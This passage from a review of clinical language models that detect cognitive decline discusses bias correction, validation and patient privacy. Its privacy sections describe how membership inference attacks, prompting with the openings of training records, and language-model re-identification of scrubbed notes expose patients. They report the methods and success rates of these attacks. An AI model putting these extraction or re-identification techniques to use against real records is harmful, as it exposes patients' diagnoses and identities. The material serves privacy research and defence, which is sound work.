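Reweighting makes errors on a small group count for more during training. It adds little computation and suits data in which the group is rare but its labels are correct. It works less well when the imbalance is extreme. To give the 191 Black patients in the Massachusetts study the same total weight as the 15,038 White patients, each Black patient would have to count about 79 times as much as each White patient, and so would any wrong label among them. In group B, reweighting would also give more weight to the 50 labels that wrongly mark people as healthy.

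Adding training examples from a group may not be enough to prevent unequal errors. Pahar and colleagues included about 40 healthy people from each multilingual group in training, and the models still wrongly flagged a third of the other healthy people in those groups. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) compares several ways of reducing gender, age, education and language bias in speech models. Similar tests seem to be missing for models that detect cognitive decline from clinical notes.

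Tran and colleagues tried to repair the labels themselves. Their method uses diagnosis codes, not notes. It treats patients without an Alzheimer's code as unknown instead of healthy, and works in four steps:

1. A first model learns to tell coded patients from the rest, and the program marks as healthy those who look least like any coded patient.
2. In each racial or ethnic group, the program marks the uncoded patients who most resemble the coded ones as cases, until the share of cases matches the population estimate.
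3. A second model trains on the corrected labels.
4. The program sets a separate threshold for each group.

The method's sensitivity was 77% to 81% across the four groups, compared with 39% to 53% for models trained on the original codes. Its positive predictive value was at most 11 percentage points lower than that of the stronger conventional model.

However, the researchers had no independent diagnoses. They counted a patient as a true case if the record had a code or a related diagnosis or drug, which gave a prevalence of 19.4% among East Asian patients, against an expected 7.4%. Hospital patients may be sicker than the general population, but many of these cases were probably false. Genetic data give the model's predictions some support, since the patients it flagged had higher inherited risk than the others. The paper reports this result for White, Hispanic and East Asian patients but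 not for African American patients.

Positive unlabeled learning also depends on who gets diagnosed. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* explains that most of these methods assume diagnosed patients are a random sample of all cases, and that this assumption often fails because severe cases are diagnosed more often. A search for people who resemble diagnosed patients may therefore miss the mildest decline.

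Separate thresholds are simpler because they need no retraining. A lower threshold for group D would find more cases but also cause many more false alarms. At UCLA, a version with group thresholds but without the extra labels did worse than the full method for three of the four groups. Separate thresholds also require accurate records of race, which the UCLA researchers lacked for some patients, and a clinic using them might flag one patient but not another with the same score. Thresholds also cannot correct an unmeasured bias. Sensitivity already looks equal in groups A and B, so researchers would see no reason to change anything.

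Deleting words such as "Black" or "Hispanic" from notes would stop a model from using them directly, but other clues would remain, such as an interpreter's presence or the name of a clinic. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger measure. They trained a second network to predict the patient's sex from the main model's vectors, and trained the main model to prevent this. The number of tasks with a sensitivity gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier could still extract information about the patient's group.

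Hiding group membership completely might not be desirable, because it would push the model towards flagging the same share of every group, which is wrong if dementia is more common in one of them. Hospitals also need to know patients' groups to check for unequal errors, so they should keep that information outside the text that the model reads.

Changing the notes would address the problem earlier. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system, ENGAGE, that would find and replace stigmatising phrases. ENGAGE has no results yet, and rewording a note would not add a concern that nobody wrote down.

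If a model detects 72% of true cases in group A and 45% in group B, only independent testing can reveal the difference. Researchers would draw a random sample from each group, including people the model did not flag, and give everyone in it a full assessment regardless of what their notes contain. With 100 true cases per group, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 63% to 80% for group A and 36% to 55% for group B, which is enough to show the gap.

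If 15% of older people have impairment, researchers would have to assess about 670 people in each group to find 100 cases per group. At the completion rate in the Indianapolis study by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, they would have to invite about 2,800 people per group.

The assessment must also be fair to each group, with tests in the patient's own language and norms that account for schooling. Pahar and colleagues used tasks in English, and none of the multilingual volunteers with cognitive impairment knew enough English to complete them. The study could therefore measure false alarms among multilingual people but not missed cases.

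## Privacy of the patients whose notes are used

Researchers usually build these models without asking the patients whose notes they use. The ethics board at Mass General Brigham waived consent for the study by Du and colleagues because it reused records already kept for the patients' care. US rules allow this if the research poses no more than minimal risk and would not be practicable without the waiver. Asking everyone would also distort the sample, since people with failing memory are probably less likely to reply. Whether the risk is minimal depends largely on how well researchers can hide the patients' identities.

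### Why notes are harder to protect than codes

Patients' names are harder to remove from clinical notes than from coded data, where a program can delete the column that contains them. In a note, the patient's name can appear in any sentence, may be misspelled, and may be next to the names of a daughter, a doctor or a street.

Notes also contain indirect identifiers, details that can point to a person without naming them. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used 100 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. The summaries no longer contained names, but annotators had marked about 6,200 indirect identifiers in them, or 62 per summary. Most were references to time, hospital departments or staff, and others concerned family, hobbies, unusual events or criminal history. A neighbour would recognise the man in the paper's invented example. He fell ill while watching a Thanksgiving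 parade from his porch, his wife is head librarian at the local community college, and one of his daughters is a prosecutor.

Such details are often the evidence of cognitive decline. In the invented note about the man who got lost driving to his daughter's house, removing the daughter and the drive would protect his privacy but also remove most of the evidence.

### Removing the identifiers

The US health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), allows two ways to de-identify a record. Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most address details and dates more precise than a year. Under expert determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small. HIPAA does not cover the resulting data, although ethics rules or contracts may still restrict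 their use (*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, 2025).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not list identifiers whose removal makes data anonymous. Data are anonymous only if nobody has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person. If a hospital replaces names with numbers and keeps the key, the notes remain personal data for the hospital. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data coded this way might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

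Removing identifiers from large collections of notes requires software. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas (*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*). Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in those notes.

| Tool | Identifiers removed | Missed per note | Removals that were correct |
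|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford TiDE | 75.9% | 13 | 80% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 11 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 96.0% | 2 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 98.3% | 1 | 70% |

TiDE would do better in normal use, where it also receives a list of each patient's real details. Sonnet's misses included local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation and the names of its buildings. Naming four categories of such terms in the prompt cut these misses from 61 to 13. De-identification software therefore needs to be adapted to each hospital, as classifiers do.

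The annotators also missed identifiers. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. Any that both the annotators and the models missed have not been counted.

De-identification tools may also score high because a test counts few types of identifier. *Morpheus* (2026) cites a test in which a locally run Llama 3 model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters in 250 German letters, but that test covered only the patient's name, birth date, number and address. In the paper's test of its own tool on Greek notes, 254 of the 271 identifiers left behind were dates of care or names of institutions, which the German test did not count.

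De-identification can also remove useful clinical text. In the Texas study, a general-purpose name detector combined with search patterns made 7,832 wrong removals, partly because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names. A similar tool could delete "Alzheimer" or "Parkinson", which are also surnames, from the notes that a dementia study needs most.

### Finding a person in a scrubbed note

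In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients can still be identified after their notes are de-identified. They scrubbed 222,949 notes from NYU Langone with a standard tool, then fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from each note, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. BERT predicted the sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Its AUROC for the borough was 0.78, compared with 0.83 on the original notes and 0.59 when it received only the diagnosis.

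In the last step, the researchers searched a list of patients for everyone who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, they found the right person 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% when they guessed the most common answer for each fact.

The experiment favours the attacker in some ways, because few outsiders have a full list of a hospital's patients or original notes to train on. But it also understates the risk, because a real attacker would use details such as a rare hobby instead of picking at random. Some of the accuracy may come from identifiers that the scrubbing tool missed.

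In *DIRI* (Morris, 2024), a language model re-identified the patients in 9% of notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, even after the best of three de-identification tools had masked all the personal details identified in them.

Public information can be used to link de-identified records to the people they describe. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Language models can now do some of this searching. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes earlier work that re-identified nine of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish their work, but a patient's accident, court case or obituary may also be online. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026) warns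 that companies can no longer safely assume that removing direct identifiers keeps legal risk low.

### How a model can reveal its training notes

A model trained on notes can reveal what was in them. It is trained to predict the text of the notes, and one way to do that is to memorise passages. A generative model that has memorised a note can reproduce the rest of it word for word when given the first few lines. Repeated text is easier to memorise, so copying old passages into new notes adds to the risk.

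In membership inference, an attacker who already has a note tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on, so the attacker labels any note with a loss below some threshold as a training note. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, define leakage as the share of training notes that the attacker labels correctly minus the share of other notes that the attacker labels wrongly. If the attacker labels 57% of the training notes and 50% of the others as training notes, the leakage is 7%.

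Every patient whose notes trained CD-Tron had received a code for mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Anyone who could show that a patient's note was in the training set would therefore learn that the patient had been given this diagnosis, even if the note was about something unrelated, such as a sprained ankle.

### Tests on clinical models

The first tests of whether models trained on clinical notes reveal patient data were fairly reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, gave the patients in MIMIC-III invented names, trained their own version of ClinicalBERT on the notes, and had the model fill in the illness after each name. Its AUROC for a patient's coded diagnoses was 0.61, compared with 0.93 for ranking illnesses by how common they were. Only 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's surname, so the model had little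 chance to learn the names. Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might succeed.

Jagannatha and colleagues found leakage of up to 7% in the generative model GPT-2 and about 2% in smaller models. Encoders such as BERT leaked less than generative models, and patients with rarer combinations of illnesses seemed more exposed.

Membership inference has remained weak in newer tests. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked a model fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital records and got an AUROC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen examples, the attack caught 1.46% of the training examples. If an attacker used this method and threshold on notes from 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, it would flag one or two of the 100 and nine of the other 900. A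 flagged person would have about a 14% chance of being in the data, compared with 10% beforehand.

Generative models fine-tuned on identifiable notes leak much more. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to suggest diagnoses. The accuracy of its first suggestion rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. But when the researchers prompted it with the openings of its training records, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, 32 of which showed that a relative had given the medical history.

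Stopping training early does not fully solve the problem. In the Yale study, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

These attacks require part of the patient's record, which few outsiders have. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what someone could extract with less information. They further pretrained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes from US family practices, also under a waiver of consent. They then prompted the model with different amounts of information about a patient and checked whether its output revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

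| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC, six diagnoses | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, with name | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, birth date, and date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The increase in the last row appeared only for patients whose notes were in the training data. The average AUROC was 0.22 lower for similar patients outside it, so the model had memorized records and was not just predicting from age and sex. A stranger would learn almost nothing from the model, but an appointment reminder contains all the details in the last row. The people most likely to see one share the patient's home or handle their affairs.

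In the last test, 36% of the memorised words came from templates such as lists of normal findings, so not all memorised text is a privacy leak. But 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, which suggests that copying text between notes makes the leak worse.

The study shows what can happen but does not estimate the usual risk, because Ronaghi and colleagues chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses and did not scrub the notes. Dementia was not one of the six diagnoses, and results differed widely among them. Scrubbing would probably have reduced the leak, though the paper notes that scrubbing tools work less well for some demographic groups.

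### Publishing CD-Tron's weights

The labelled notes are not public, but Guan and colleagues have published CD-Tron's code and weights on GitHub and Hugging Face. Other hospitals can therefore test the model on their own patients, or continue training it on a small local sample instead of labelling thousands of sections. Researchers can also check details that the paper omits, such as which size of GatorTron CD-Tron uses.

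Publishing a model is risky because nobody can recall it once others have copied it. It also gives attackers the model's internal values, which made attacks more effective in tests by Jagannatha and colleagues. Lehman and colleagues point out that anyone can download a model built on the MIMIC notes, even though people usually have to complete training to get the notes themselves.

CD-Tron probably poses little privacy risk. It is a classifier that outputs a number rather than text, and it was trained for only two passes over its note sections. Both GatorTron's pretraining notes and the Massachusetts sections were de-identified beforehand. The main remaining concern is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a copy of a patient's note tries to determine whether it was in the training data. No published test seems to have measured CD-Tron's privacy risk.

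The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat the model as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

### How the protections compare

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
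|---|---|---|
| Running the model inside the hospital | Notes reaching an outside company | Misuse by staff, and leaks if the hospital later shares a trained model |
| Access agreements | Anonymous and careless use | Re-identification by someone who breaks the agreement |
| Differential privacy | Models revealing any single record | Disclosure from the notes themselves |
| Synthetic notes | The need to share real notes | Passages copied from real notes, unless the generator is private too |

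Open models can run in the cloud as well as locally. Du and colleagues ran both Llama 2 and GPT-4 on commercial clouds that the hospital group had secured. In such cases a contract protects the notes, and Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's service under an agreement that the provider would neither keep the notes nor train on them. Tian and colleagues' agentic workflow used a model small enough to run on a hospital's own server. Prompting also leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot memorise the notes unless somebody later trains it on them.

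Access agreements make users accountable but do not make patients harder to recognise from their notes. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, adds a technical barrier. From March 2029, researchers with a permit are due to work on most kinds of health data inside secure computer systems and take out only non-personal results, so they could not take out a model that had memorised notes. Patients will be able to opt out of this use of their data.

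Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of notes that differ by one record, *M* the training method, which involves some randomness, and *S* any set of possible results. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means that the result would be almost as likely without the record, so the model can reveal little about it. The probabilities with and without the record differ by a factor of at most 1.1 when *ε* = 0.1, 7.4 when *ε* = 2 and about 400 when *ε* = 6. *δ* is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To meet the condition, the training algorithm limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise.

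Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports results for models trained to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. F1 fell from 0.52 without differential privacy to 0.33 at *ε* = 6 and 0.26 at *ε* = 2, using the best private method in each case. Membership inference had an AUROC of 0.565 against the ordinary model and about 0.5, no better than guessing, against the private ones. This attack barely worked even without differential privacy, but the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the family-practice study shows that some attacks are much stronger.

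Differential privacy reduces performance less on other tasks. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) split one hospital's data by care unit to simulate separate sites that train a shared model without pooling their records. Differential privacy lowered the model's AUROC for predicting death only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.896. According to the paper, a single measure can hide the loss in performance. Detecting cognitive decline is also a yes-or-no task, but with few positive examples. Researchers do not seem to have measured how much differential privacy reduces performance on this task.

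The formula applies to one record, but a patient may have many. If a patient has ten notes and each counts as a separate record, a guarantee of *ε* = 2 for each note weakens to *ε* = 20 for the patient. At that level, including the patient's notes could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of almost 500 million. Training therefore has to limit each patient's contribution or treat all of a patient's notes as one record.

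Baroud and colleagues apply differential privacy to the text itself, replacing only the words that their software recognises as indirect identifiers. In the example in their paper, *ε* is 25 for each word, so the probability of a given replacement can differ by a factor of about 72 billion depending on the original word. The formal guarantee therefore means very little, and any real protection comes from the changed words. In the example note, the software changed a Thanksgiving parade to a "Trinity Month march" and 30 years of smoking to 50 months of alcohol, but it kept the detail that the man's wife was a librarian at a community college.

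Synthetic notes, which a model writes after training on real ones, can still expose patients. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a review, describes a study in which a generator trained on raw notes produced realistic identities, and recommends de-identifying the notes first. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) presents a generator trained with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee also covers the notes it writes, however they are later used. But Dufour and Duncan's classifiers trained on private synthetic notes reached an F1 of only about 0.22, even at *ε* = 6. The generator's notes lacked much of the variety of real ones, including rare diagnostic patterns. This would hurt a cognitive decline model, because relatives describe failing memory in many different ways.

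### The flag as sensitive information

When a model flags possible cognitive decline, it adds new health information to the patient's record. A patient who saw a doctor about blood pressure may not know that anyone suspects a memory problem, and the suspicion may be wrong. If others learn of it, it could affect the patient's work or insurance.

In the US, HIPAA lets hospitals and clinics use notes for treatment without asking the patient, so they need no separate permission to run a model as part of care. Staff who treat the patient can see whether the model has flagged possible cognitive decline. Other staff should see only what their jobs require, and an insurer only what it needs to pay for a memory test. The doctor may discuss the flag with a relative involved in the patient's care if the patient agrees or does not object. A relative who manages the patient's online account might read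 about the flag before the patient does.

Patients have a right to see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and US rules generally require hospitals to release notes electronically without delay. If a doctor copies a model's flag into a note, the patient can therefore read it before anyone has explained it. No general federal rule requires clinics to tell patients that software has searched their notes. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

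In the EU, the GDPR lets hospitals process health data only for certain purposes, such as care, or research with safeguards. The Court of Justice has ruled that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data, even if the inference is wrong, so it also covers a model's mistaken flag for cognitive decline. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which is another reason for a doctor to read the flagged sentence before the clinic acts.

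Some patients would rather not know that a model has found signs of cognitive decline in their notes. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which many European countries have ratified, protects that wish. To respect it, a clinic would have to ask all its older patients, before running the model, whether they want to hear the result, because asking only the flagged patients would reveal it. The clinic could also ask whom else it may tell, while the patients can still decide for themselves.

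A flag is not evidence that someone cannot consent. The ability to decide depends on the decision and can vary from day to day, and many people with MCI or mild dementia can still decide whether to take a short memory test. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide until someone shows otherwise. If a person cannot consent, US research rules allow a legally authorised representative to do so, while researchers in England and Wales must consult someone who knows the person.

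That representative may be the daughter whose remark led to the flag and who already pays the man's bills, so her interests may not match his. She may also have spoken to the doctor in confidence. HIPAA allows a hospital to withhold a relative's confidential remark from the patient if releasing it would probably reveal who made it. A clinician would need to check for such remarks before software showed a patient the sentence behind a flag.
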